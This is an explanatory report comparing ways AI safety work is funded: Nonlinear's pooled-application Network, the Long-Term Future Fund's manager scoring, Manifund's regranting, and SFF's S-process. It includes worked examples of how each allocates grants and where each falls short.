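# The Nonlinear Network compared with other AI safety funding channels

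## How the Nonlinear Network passes applications to private donors

The Nonlinear Network was a service for people seeking funding for AI safety work, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Nonlinear, a small organisation that funds and starts AI safety projects, launched it in April 2023. Applicants submitted one application that several dozen private donors could read, and each donor decided independently whether to give. Nonlinear especially had in mind donors who were earning to give, meaning they had taken a well-paid job in order to donate much of their income. The practice comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

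A service like the Nonlinear Network pools applications, but donors keep their own money and make their own decisions. Suppose ten donors have $20,000 each and a researcher asks for $60,000. If the donors pool their money, they give $200,000 to a manager, who makes one decision about the project. If they pool their judgements, each donor puts a value on the project and a rule combines these values into one amount. If they pool only applications, all ten read the same form, and the researcher needs three who will each give their full $20,000. The other seven cannot stop the grant, even if they think the project is harmful.

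This report compares the Nonlinear Network with four other channels. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donors' money and let its fund managers decide how to grant it, until the fund closed in August 2026. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, has a programme that gives regrantors budgets of other people's money to grant at their own discretion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses its S-process, or "simulation process", to turn several evaluators' valuations into grant amounts for one or two very rich funders. Lightspeed Grants, which ran a fast round in 2023, also combined evaluators' judgements. Its money came mostly from Jaan Tallinn, who is also SFF's main funder.

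### The funders of 2022–23 and the loss of FTX

A few institutions supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety when Nonlinear started. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of public grant databases, lists Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as the largest funder, with about $46 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and its median AI safety grant was about $257,000. SFF gave about $30 million that year, with a median grant of $100,000. The LTFF was the natural place for an individual to apply because its median grant was only $25,000, but it had far less to give, an estimated $4.3 million for AI safety that year.

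The FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had been another large funder for a few months. It opened in February 2022 and by August had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million, compared with about $10 million that the LTFF had spent on the field since 2017.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Five months later, some grantees still had not received their grants and others feared they would have to pay theirs back, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

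Private donors could have filled part of the funding gap, but they and the applicants did not know of each other. Nonlinear had spoken to dozens of people earning to give, who commonly complained that they wanted to fund good AI safety projects but did not know where to find them. Would-be applicants often knew of only one or two funders ("LTFF or bust", as some put it) and gave up after one refusal or before applying. Large funders also had a reason to pass over small requests, because much of the work of checking an applicant is the same for $10,000 as for $100,000. Private donors don't have this overhead, but they usually have no open call or application form.

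### The Nonlinear Emergency Fund

Nonlinear began its first attempt to connect applicants with donors two days after the FTX bankruptcy. It offered bridge grants of less than $10,000 to people who had been counting on Future Fund money, and the application form took under ten minutes. The small budget came from the personal money of people at Nonlinear and of donors earning to give. Nonlinear also asked other funders to get in touch.

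Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees, but warned in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* that it could respond only to donors with a serious chance of giving more than $250,000. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a list of readers who wanted to help, referred smaller donors to Nonlinear.

Nonlinear's *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023), the post that launched the Network, describes how applications reached donors. Nonlinear put every application whose author consented into Airtable, an online database, and gave about 30 donors access. The donors could investigate applicants together in a shared Slack workspace. Some, including Alexander, looked at Nonlinear's recommendations and then left the choice to Nonlinear, while others preferred to choose for themselves. Together they granted about $500,000, far more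 than Nonlinear had expected.

Nonlinear estimated, without a comparison group, that sharing the applications had possibly brought money to four times as many people, and ten times as much in donations, as keeping them to itself would have. If taken literally, this means that the fund would have moved about $50,000 without sharing, and that the average recipient got two and a half times as much as they otherwise would have. That is not absurd for a fund that started with a small budget and a ceiling of $10,000 per grant. But some of the same people, though nobody knows how many, could have got money through Open Philanthropy's call.

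I would not expect the multiples to carry over to ordinary times anyway.

The Future Fund had already chosen most of the people who applied in November 2022, so donors were picking from a list that professional grantmakers had screened. The emergency also made donors want to help. An open call lacks both the prior screening and the emergency.

### The Network step by step

The Network kept the shared database but was no longer limited to emergency funding. Applicants filled in a form or pasted in an application written for another funder, and they could apply while still waiting for an answer elsewhere. Nonlinear accepted applications from individuals and organisations for technical research, forecasting, field-building and other work relevant to AI safety. It told applicants they could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to a few million. Nonlinear moved the deadline from 17 May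 2023 to 24 May to make room for the submission deadline of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

Donors also had to apply to join the round, by 24 May. Nonlinear promised them access soon afterwards to a database of applications that matched their interests, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), forecasting, field-building or "moonshots". A donor who liked a project could write to the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to help coordinate. Donors didn't have to reply to applicants they weren't interested in. Nonlinear advertised this as a benefit, since donors would avoid awkward rejections and a flood of sales pitches. Applicants could therefore be rejected without hearing back or learning why.

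Nonlinear made no funding decisions in this scheme, whereas in the earlier Emergency Fund some donors had let it decide for them.

The number of donors is less certain than the launch post's title suggests. Nonlinear published the announcement on two forums, reporting about 30 funders so far in one version and about 50 in the other. In neither version did it give the amount these donors meant to spend, which would matter more to an applicant than the number of donors. All the money was the donors' own. The network appealed to small donors because it offered a ready-made list of projects and full control over each gift. However, donors had to evaluate the projects themselves or find someone else's evaluation to rely on.

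### What came of the first round

There is little evidence about the Network's results. Foresight Institute's *Nonlinear Network Information Session* is an undated talk by Nonlinear co-founder Kat Woods. The institute's summary of the talk calls the first funding round "successful" but gives no figure. It also credits the Network to Foresight, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, although Nonlinear's launch posts do not mention Foresight. Searches found no total for the round, no list of grants and no later round. A reader asked under the launch post whether the Network would run again, and nobody had answered by May 2024. A comment on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a figure of $1 million for "Nonlinear fund and donors", but this is the commenter's unsourced guess for 2024.

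Woods planned further rounds with matching and quadratic funding. In a matching scheme, a central pot adds to what individual donors give. Quadratic funding is a form of matching that favours projects with many supporters. It adds up the square roots of the individual contributions and squares the result, and the pot pays the difference between that figure and what the donors gave. If a hundred people gave $10 each, the project would be entitled to $100,000, including $99,000 from the pot, whereas a single donation of $1,000 would receive no match. In practice, organisers scale these amounts down to fit the pot. Either scheme would have made the Network a hybrid, because somebody would have had to provide pooled money to be distributed according to donors' individual choices.

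Manifold Markets, the forecasting company from which Manifund grew, kept notes of an interview with one applicant, Gabe Mukobi, who had started the Stanford AI Alignment group and wanted money for a summer research project. Mukobi already had an Open Philanthropy grant for field-building but had never applied for research funding. Mukobi chose the Network because the form seemed simple, the deadline was well timed, and it offered contact with a more diverse set of funders than the few large ones whose views dominated the field. Mukobi had also just recommended the Network to other people and thought it would be good to try it out. Planning took about 20 hours and the budget less than an hour, so the form itself took little time for someone who already had a plan. This account explains why the Network appealed to one applicant, but it doesn't show how others fared or what results the Network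 had.

The round had some effects at Manifund in the summer of 2023. Anton Makiievskyi, a former poker player who was earning to give, volunteered there and invited top Network applicants to post their proposals on the platform. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, started a $30,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple for research on steering AI models through their internal activations, and cited "great feedback" on Thiergart from reviewers in the Network. This grant is the most concrete effect on record. The money came from Manifund's regrantors, but the reviewers' feedback helped to secure it, so a count of grants by Network donors alone would miss part of the effect of pooling applications.

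### Trust in an intermediary that makes no decisions

Applicants and donors both had to rely on Nonlinear, even though it gave out no money. It received the applicants' plans and budgets, admitted the donors, and sorted the applications by interest before donors saw them. If it had left out an application, by mistake or on purpose, the applicant would simply have heard nothing, as normally happened after a rejection.

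One reader of the launch post asked for a "mechanically checkable tool", perhaps open-source software, that would prevent Nonlinear from interfering with who could apply to whom. Another liked the idea but did not trust Nonlinear to run it, because of earlier complaints. In November 2022, an anonymous commenter on *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* had passed on second-hand claims that Nonlinear treated staff badly, which Woods disputed. Nonlinear replied on the launch post that forum moderators had since banned two users for creating about eight fake accounts, and that in any case it was only helping funders and applicants find each other.

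That answer partly addresses the fear of biased grants, but not the request for an audit, which was about who gets to see what. In that discussion, Nonlinear offered applicants no way to check which donors had received their applications.

In September 2023, Ben Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which set out allegations about how Nonlinear's founders had treated former employees. He cautioned that much of the material came from a search for negative information. Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims in the post. In December 2023, Woods published a long rebuttal, *Nonlinear's Evidence: Debunking False and Misleading Claims*.

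### grantmaking.ai, a public repository

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement from April 2026, describes a newer project that makes the pooled application public. It is a database of organisations, researchers and projects that work on existential risk from AI. The team, whose lead developer is Matt Brooks, fills in the first profiles from public sources. The people profiled can then take over their profiles and add what only they know, such as how long their money will last and where else they have applied. Experienced reviewers publish their favourite projects with reasons, and other users can comment or endorse.

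The Network is mainly intended for donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more to give, who are richer than most people who earn to give. But small donors can also read public profiles without requesting access, and applicants can see that their profiles are posted. This provides much of what the commenter wanted from Nonlinear in 2023. Donors can also see one another's opinions, and the first round required applicants to update their pages if they received money from elsewhere. This makes it less likely that two donors will unknowingly fill the same gap.

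Openness has drawbacks. Applicants have to make most of their request public, though they may keep certain sensitive details private. Reviewers who read each other's comments may also stop thinking independently. When a reader warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names, the team replied that it had considered hiding scores from other reviewers but decided against it for the first round.

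That round distributed $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Makiievskyi, the volunteer who had sought out Network applicants for Manifund three years earlier, funded it. The three initial reviewers, including Abramovitch, were Manifund regrantors, and Manifund helped with the payouts, according to its *Find funding, fast*. Unlike the repository, which pools applications for any interested donor, the round had a single donor advised by a small panel. The organisers also set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to regrant.

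Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports 581 applications and 33 funded projects, about one in eighteen, with an average grant of $30,303. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and a donor looking for projects could start with those that did not receive money. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that opened in July 2026, already imports applications from the site. Its team had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but had not announced a second round as of 1 November 2026.

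## Delegating the decision to fund managers or regrantors

The Network left donors to judge whether a project was any good, which is the hardest part of giving. Donors who don't want to do this can give their money to the managers of a pooled fund, such as the LTFF, or to one of Manifund's regrantors, who then decide which projects to fund.

### How the LTFF decided

The LTFF specialised in projects too new or too small for larger funders. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money until 2023, when it switched to adding $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, partly because the LTFF wanted to depend on it less.

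The Long-Term Future Fund rejected some applications after a first look (a "desk rejection"). The chair assigned each of the others to a fund manager, called the "principal investigator", who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could then add scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score passed its funding bar, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by late summer 2023.

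Averaging fund managers' scores favors projects that one manager is enthusiastic about. Suppose the bar is 2.9 and three managers score a project 5, 2 and 2. The average is 3, so it passes, while a project that all three score at 2.8 fails. But if one of the managers who gave the first project a 2 instead thinks it is harmful and gives it -3, the average drops to 1.3 and the project is rejected. No donor on the Network could veto a project this way.

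The fund managers' rule of thumb was to fund a project if one of them was very excited about it and the others were neutral, because they expected the biggest successes to come from such grants rather than from ones everybody mildly liked. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites that introduce people to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who looked closely were not convinced that it met the bar. Some worried that the group had taken on too many projects, or that poor websites would put newcomers off the field. The managers voted to approve it.

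Most applications never got this much discussion. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund until 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that by default only one manager looked at an application, and the chair then checked it. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Donors who believed they were paying for a committee's judgement were therefore often getting one manager's judgement, checked by the chair.

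### What a donation to the fund bought

The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Over the next eleven months it accepted 19.3% (159 of 825) and paid out grants averaging about $38,000. It had raised its bar, first because the field had less money after FTX collapsed and then because the fund itself ran short.

Because the funding bar depends on donations, a small donor's extra money pays for projects that would otherwise just miss it. To show donors what those projects were like, the Long-Term Future Fund combined real applications into fictional ones and sorted them by how much money it would need before it funded them. With only $100,000 for six months, it might still pay a highly recommended computer science graduate $55,000 to look for new ways in which AI models fail. With $5 million, it might also spend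 $15,000 on translating a series of blog posts into Spanish. The celebrated grants in a fund's reports are therefore a poor guide to what the next $1,000 will fund. The managers acknowledged this and told donors who knew of something better to give there instead.

### Delays and closure

The fund's workload grew much faster than its staff. It received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, after Bergal replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. Managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the all-time mean was 54 days, so some people waited far longer.

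Things got worse for a while in 2023, when the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its bar for funding, because it didn't know how much money it would have. One person who had applied in April commented under a Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report that the fund hadn't answered two emails over four months, and the fund apologised for missing them. Four months of silence is not much better than a refusal for someone deciding whether to turn down a job.

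On 1 July 2025 EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which also runs conferences and an online forum for the movement. The merger paused the processing of new grants for two months. According to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, the LTFF then gave priority to registered charities and told all other applicants to allow extra time. This put individuals at a disadvantage, although supporting them had been a large part of the fund's purpose.

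The director of EA Funds acknowledged in spring 2026 that some applicants had "waited too long for decisions" and blamed the lack of full-time leadership. But Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) at the end, doubts in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers develop deep views of a field, because they spend little time doing the work they fund. Parikh also wanted to make grants that were legally awkward for CEA, such as those to individuals, companies and policy advocates. By then, other funders had begun funding the same kinds of work as the LTFF, and its managers wanted to do other things.

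I think each is right about half of the problem. People rarely have both first-hand knowledge and the time to answer applicants promptly.

The managers had about $3.7 million left. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time. It accepts donations of any size and expects most grants to be below $150,000, but it has no track record yet. Giving What We Can lists it as an option without recommending it and plans to evaluate it in early 2027, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Some LTFF managers also continue part-time at the smaller AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which scores applications in the same way as the LTFF, according to its *Our grantmaking process*. Small donors who want a pooled fund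 currently have to choose between these two.

### Regranting at Manifund

Bergal had also suggested addressing the LTFF's difficulties by turning it into a collection of independent regrantors. The FTX Future Fund had tried regranting in 2022, and Manifund adopted the idea in 2023.

A donor gives money to Manifund, a registered charity, and assigns it to one or more regrantors. A regrantor finds a project, or picks one from the proposals on the site, and publishes an explanation of the grant. Manifund checks that the grant is legal, genuine and within its charitable mission, then pays. It leaves the regrantor to judge whether the project is the best use of the money. Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025, it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a recommendation.

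Manifund's regranting programme started because an anonymous donor, "D", offered $1.5 million to fund regrantors. It launched with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, and invited projects that needed $1,000 to $200,000 to seek funding. D's money funded the five largest budgets, which went to well-known people. Manifund funded the smaller budgets itself, mainly from an SFF grant, and used them to try out people with little or no record as grantmakers.

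Most of the famous regrantors were too busy for the role. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made nine grants, but much of the other large budgets went unspent until the last weeks of 2023. So many recommendations arrived then that Manifund had to turn down two it would normally have approved. Manifund noted that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared in December.

For 2025, Manifund announced ten regrantors with at least $100,000 each and had raised $2.25 million at that point. The group grew to 13. By mid-2026, Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, showed 146 grants in that cycle, totalling $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. Since 2023 the programme had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000, which is less than half the LTFF's average. For 2026, Manifund is seeking $2 million to repeat the programme and would like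 $5 million, enough for 15 proven regrantors to start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

Manifund aims its fundraising at people earning to give who donate $50,000 or more a year, and asks them to add 5% for its own costs. But anyone can donate to a proposal alongside the regrantors, and can read the regrantors' reasons first. In 2023 about 40 people gave $95,000 to individual projects, while hardly anyone added to a regrantor's budget. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, raised $238,000 on the site in the 2025 cycle, of which $135,000 came from regrantors. Small donors have used Manifund much as Nonlinear hoped donors would use the Network, choosing projects themselves with an expert's opinion available.

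### The case for using regrantors

Manifund's main argument is that a professional grantmaker can only know so many people, whereas a working researcher hears about a promising student or a stalled project before anyone has written an application. Manifund also claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, because each regrantor starts with the best few opportunities they know of, while a fund that has already made its best grants is left with ones close to its minimum standard. The claim no longer holds if regrantors run out of good ideas or all know the same people.

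Regrantors can also seek out projects. Joel Becker offered the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness when Long was otherwise planning to apply for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. A fund that waits for applications would probably have missed this opportunity.

Publishing their reasons seems to make regrantors think more carefully. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker recalls that having a budget meant thinking harder about decisions that had previously been more like a hobby. The size of the budget mattered less than feeling responsible for the results and "not wanting to look dumb publicly".

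### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's best-known success is a grant to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability was a workable research agenda. Researchers in this field study how structure forms inside an AI model during training, especially when the model changes abruptly, to understand what it has learned. The team became the research organisation Timaeus.

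Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and put in $100,000. According to Manifund, Hubinger's funding and endorsement led Rachel Weinberg, who worked at Manifund, and Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research training programme MATS, to add money. With a contribution from Marcus Abramovitch, the total came to $143,200 in August 2023. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting. Donors could see from public information that Hubinger was an expert, but only Hubinger knew the team well enough to judge it.

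Richardson elsewhere counts support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project is good. But at least two of the four regrantors here were partly relying on the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, also remembers a "game of chicken" over who would go first, in which regrantors all thought Timaeus was obviously good but weren't sure whose budget should pay for it.

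SFF later gave Timaeus $500,000. Timaeus then merged with an organisation called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if its own early grant to Timaeus had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has ever budgeted for regranting.

I don't think the sum supports that conclusion. A grant doesn't buy shares, and the size of a later grant shows how much a large funder is willing to spend on an organisation, which is some evidence of quality but little evidence of how much good the work has done. More importantly, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, though Hoogland believes the public endorsements helped significantly in securing money from SFF and others. Both agree that the grant let the team start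 months earlier. Several months of good research may easily be worth $143,200, but that is a much smaller claim than crediting the grant with a share of $160 million.

### Grants that fitted less well

Manifund picked its showcase grants after seeing how they turned out. If a few grants produce most of the value, donors should want to know about them. But the list doesn't show how many similar grants failed, or what the successful grantees would have done without the money. Apollo Research, another grantee on the list, had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors gave it $335,000.

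Richardson also discusses three grants that seemed a poor fit for the programme:

| Grant | Regrantor | Richardson's worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new benchmark | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Confidential plans, an established grantee, and a risk of speeding up AI progress |
| $250,000 to the Center for AI Safety for a publication | Dan Hendrycks | Hendrycks runs the center |
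| $100,000 to SaferAI for general support | Adam Gleave | Rapid growth under inexperienced leaders, and other funders already involved |

Together these come to $550,000, about a tenth of everything the programme has given out. In response, Gleave pointed out that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, and Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old. Richardson, who calls the review a set of low-confidence takes, complains that a donor who wants to support Hendrycks's own organisation can do so directly and gains nothing from going through a regrantor. Richardson doesn't say the projects were bad.

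The review is useful, but it selects for fit rather than results. A better test would be to take a random sample of the 331 grants and find out what each one achieved and whether someone else would have funded it.

### Compared with the Network

Both forms of delegation save the donor a lot of work. LTFF donors had to judge one fund and a regrantor's backers have to judge one person, while donors on the Network had to choose from a database of projects. EA Funds argues that most individuals will do better through a fund, because they tend to hear only about visible organisations and have to do almost all the work of checking each grant themselves. It makes an exception for well-connected donors who know the field. The Network's donors had better access to small projects than EA Funds assumes individuals have, but they still had to do the checking.

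Manifund's one week looks much faster than the LTFF's 29 days, but it starts when a regrantor recommends a grant, whereas the LTFF's figure includes the evaluation. A researcher whom a regrantor already knows may have money within days, while a stranger who posts a proposal may wait indefinitely, much like an applicant to the Network.

LTFF managers and regrantors are often the same kind of people, researchers and organisers who make grants on the side. The regrantor usually knows more about the particular grantee, but people are most likely to overrate their friends and former students, and nobody else has to agree to the regrantor's choice. The LTFF raised similar concerns, and one former manager came to distrust a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Expertise on the Network depended entirely on who had joined and whose advice they took.

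When the LTFF rejected a project, none of its donors' pooled money could go to that project. Applicants could try other funders, but the LTFF rarely referred them. Zhang and colleagues mention at least two referrals in a period with 825 applications. On Manifund, as on the Network, a project needs only one person with money to say yes. The chance of this is smaller than the number of regrantors suggests, because regrantors generally prefer projects they have found themselves. The LTFF moved closer to the Network's approach only as it shut down, when it shared open applications with Lightcone Commons for other funders to consider. It sent almost every one whose author had agreed to this.

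## Combining several evaluators' judgements in the S-process and Lightspeed Grants

SFF uses software to turn the separate opinions of about a dozen evaluators into a list of grants, rather than relying on one committee or regrantor.

Almost all the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who was the only funder of the main rounds in 2024 and 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also contributed about $1.5 million for four organisations in the second half of 2023. Small donors can't add money to these rounds, but they can use some of what SFF publishes.

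### Getting into a round

Applicants first need a speculation grant, a fast grant from one of about 40 trusted people called speculators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* puts the speculators' combined budget at about $20 million, all from Tallinn. Applicants use one form to apply for both the speculation grant and the next round. A single speculator can approve a request in as little as a week, but no response date is guaranteed.

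The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that more than 95% of the applications its recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Recommenders rarely add an application themselves, so applicants who fail to convince any speculator have little chance of being evaluated. SFF also can't fund individuals unless a charity agrees to receive the money for them, which makes it less useful than the Network to a lone researcher.

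The speculation grant counts as an advance. If an applicant has received $Y and the round later recommends $Z, SFF adds max(0, Z − Y), so the applicant never returns money. In 2024, a lab at the Australian National University had a speculation grant of $480,000, but the round recommended only $32,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Under the rule, the lab keeps the $480,000.

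Speculators who make such grants lose influence. In SFF's example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 grants $50,000. The round's recommenders later judge that this money did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had matched the round's best one. Tallinn decides how much budget to give back to speculators as a whole, which in this example triples the $33,000 to $99,000. With the remaining $150,000, the speculator now has $249,000 to grant. A speculator who backs a project that the recommenders think worthless gets nothing back.

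This rewards speculators for predicting the recommenders' tastes. Speculators can fund unusual projects, but they will have less to give next time if the recommenders disagree with their choices.

### Valuing each further dollar

For each round, SFF invites a new group of recommenders in consultation with Tallinn. They must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, and they investigate the ones that interest them. Each recommender then gives a project a marginal value function, which is their estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do.

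In 2021, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and the curve between the two. If the curve is a straight line that falls from v at the first dollar to zero at N dollars, the nth dollar is worth v(1 − n/N).

This gave applicants a reason to ask for a lot. If a group can use $100,000, its 80,000th dollar is valued at a fifth of its first. If the group persuades a recommender that it could use $400,000, that dollar is valued at four fifths of the first, even though the group would spend it on the same thing. Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but one participating recommender thought these adjustments did not come close to fully correcting the problem. SFF was planning to let recommenders enter any decreasing function.

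Recommenders could also assign value to "hold", an imaginary organisation that represented saving the money for a later round. In the second round of 2021, each recommender would have held back a substantial part of the money if they had controlled all of it, but together they found enough projects to spend nearly everything.

### Taking turns with the money

The algorithm lets the recommenders take turns allocating money. In 2021, it handed out $1,000 per turn. The recommender gave it to the project where they thought the next dollar would do the most good, taking into account what others had already given. Each allocation lowered the estimated value of giving that project more.

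In this hypothetical example, recommenders A and B direct $100,000 each. The letters x, y and z stand for the money each project has received so far, in thousands of dollars.

| Project | Value of the next dollar to A | Value of the next dollar to B | Grant if they take turns | Grant if their values are averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 − 0.05x | −10 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Y | 4 − 0.04y | 6 − 0.06y | $29,000 | $83,000 |
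| Z | 0 | 8 − 0.0533z | $71,000 | $117,000 |

When they take turns, A gives everything to X, because even after $100,000 A values the next dollar to X at 5 and the first dollar to Y at only 4. B starts with Z, where the value of the next dollar falls from 8 to 6 after about $37,500. B then splits the rest between Z and Y so that the next dollar to each is worth the same, which is about 4.2 when B's money runs out.

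Averaging gives X nothing because its first dollar is worth (10 − 10)/2 = 0, and later dollars are worth less. The whole $200,000 goes to Y and Z, split so that the average value of another dollar to either is about 0.9.

When the evaluators take turns, X gets $100,000 whether B considers it harmful or merely useless, with a value of 0. Under averaging, X gets nothing if B considers it harmful and about $97,000 if B values it at 0. A method that treats useless and harmful projects alike is exposed to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several independent actors tends to decide.

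### Discussion and the funder's control

The first allocation is a draft. Recommenders discuss their valuations over several meetings and choose the topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. In 2021, the software highlighted where recommenders disagreed. Recommenders can revise their functions until the last meeting ends, so B can try to stop the grant to X by persuading A that it would do harm.

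Tallinn also fills in functions for how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct a further dollar, and these determine who gets the most turns. In the example, A and B had equal shares. If Tallinn had let A direct the whole $200,000, X would have received about $156,000, Y $44,000 and Z nothing. The choice of whom to trust can therefore matter more than the recommenders' assessments of a particular project.

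The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had three groups of recommenders in its 2025 round: six on the main track, three on a track about using AI to strengthen freedom, and three on a track about fairness. SFF had expected the freedom group to direct $2–4 million, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the group directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main group's $14.97 million. Much of the freedom group's money went to projects not specifically about freedom, since recommenders could fund applications from any track.

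Finally, Tallinn can adjust the amounts or make grants that the S-process did not recommend. He gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while the second round of 2023 was still under way. The round recommended $223,000 for the group.

### Enthusiasts and objectors

SFF says that the S-process favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion. Unlike an LTFF manager, a recommender can't block such a project with a very low score.

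Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, which SFF marks with one asterisk for one objector and two for two or more. In 2024, at least two recommenders disendorsed a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, funded entirely through the freedom track. In 2025, at least two disendorsed $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, and at least one disendorsed $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology. Other donors can see from the asterisks that someone objected, but SFF doesn't give the reasons next to them, so donors can't tell whether the objectors expected harm or just waste.

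The "synthetic mean" recommender is a simulated participant whose value functions are an equal-weighted average of everyone else's, which gives the group's overall view some weight. In the example, it would give X nothing, but it controls only its own share of the money, so X would still get A's $100,000.

The synthetic mean directed $1.69 million in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025, only about a tenth of the money in each round. FAR AI, a research organisation, received $676,000 of its $919,000 in 2025 this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the freedom group and nothing from the synthetic mean. The other evaluators may still have thought well of MIRI, because the freedom group's money may already have covered what they would have wanted to fund. The synthetic mean also put $108,000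 into Ovelle Bio, so averaging doesn't necessarily remove controversial grants.

### Scale, timing and dependence on one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants have grown from about $2 million in its first round, in late 2019, to $19.86 million in the main round of 2024 and $34.92 million in 2025. SFF tends to give more than it expects. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives an estimate of $5–15 million for 2024, and the estimate for 2025 was $10–20 million.

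SFF estimates $20–40 million in funding for 2026, but this includes separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so only part of it will go to AI safety. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April. SFF expected to announce the main round's recommendations in September and the other rounds' by the end of November. Searches found no published recommendations from any of the rounds.

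A round takes six to eight months, far longer than a regrantor needs. Speculation grants partly offset the delay, since most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. But an applicant who gets only a small advance still has to wait for the rest.

Relying on Tallinn also carries a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, a crash in AI companies' valuations could shrink SFF and Coefficient Giving at the same time. A commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether this would matter much, because money for AI safety might also be worth far less after such a crash. Even so, organisations that rely on these funders would still have to pay their staff.

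### What small donors can use

In 2025, SFF began making some of its recommendations as matching pledges. Tallinn promises an organisation up to a certain amount if it raises money from other people by a deadline. The organisation chooses the rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. Choosing a pledge improves its chances in the S-process, because the algorithm takes into account the outside money the pledge should attract.

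The 2025 round offered 29 organisations matching pledges worth $8.83 million. Tallinn matched outside donations to MIRI dollar for dollar, up to $1,392,000. FAR AI chose a matching rate of 0.25, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3, so it had to raise only $90,000 to collect $270,000.

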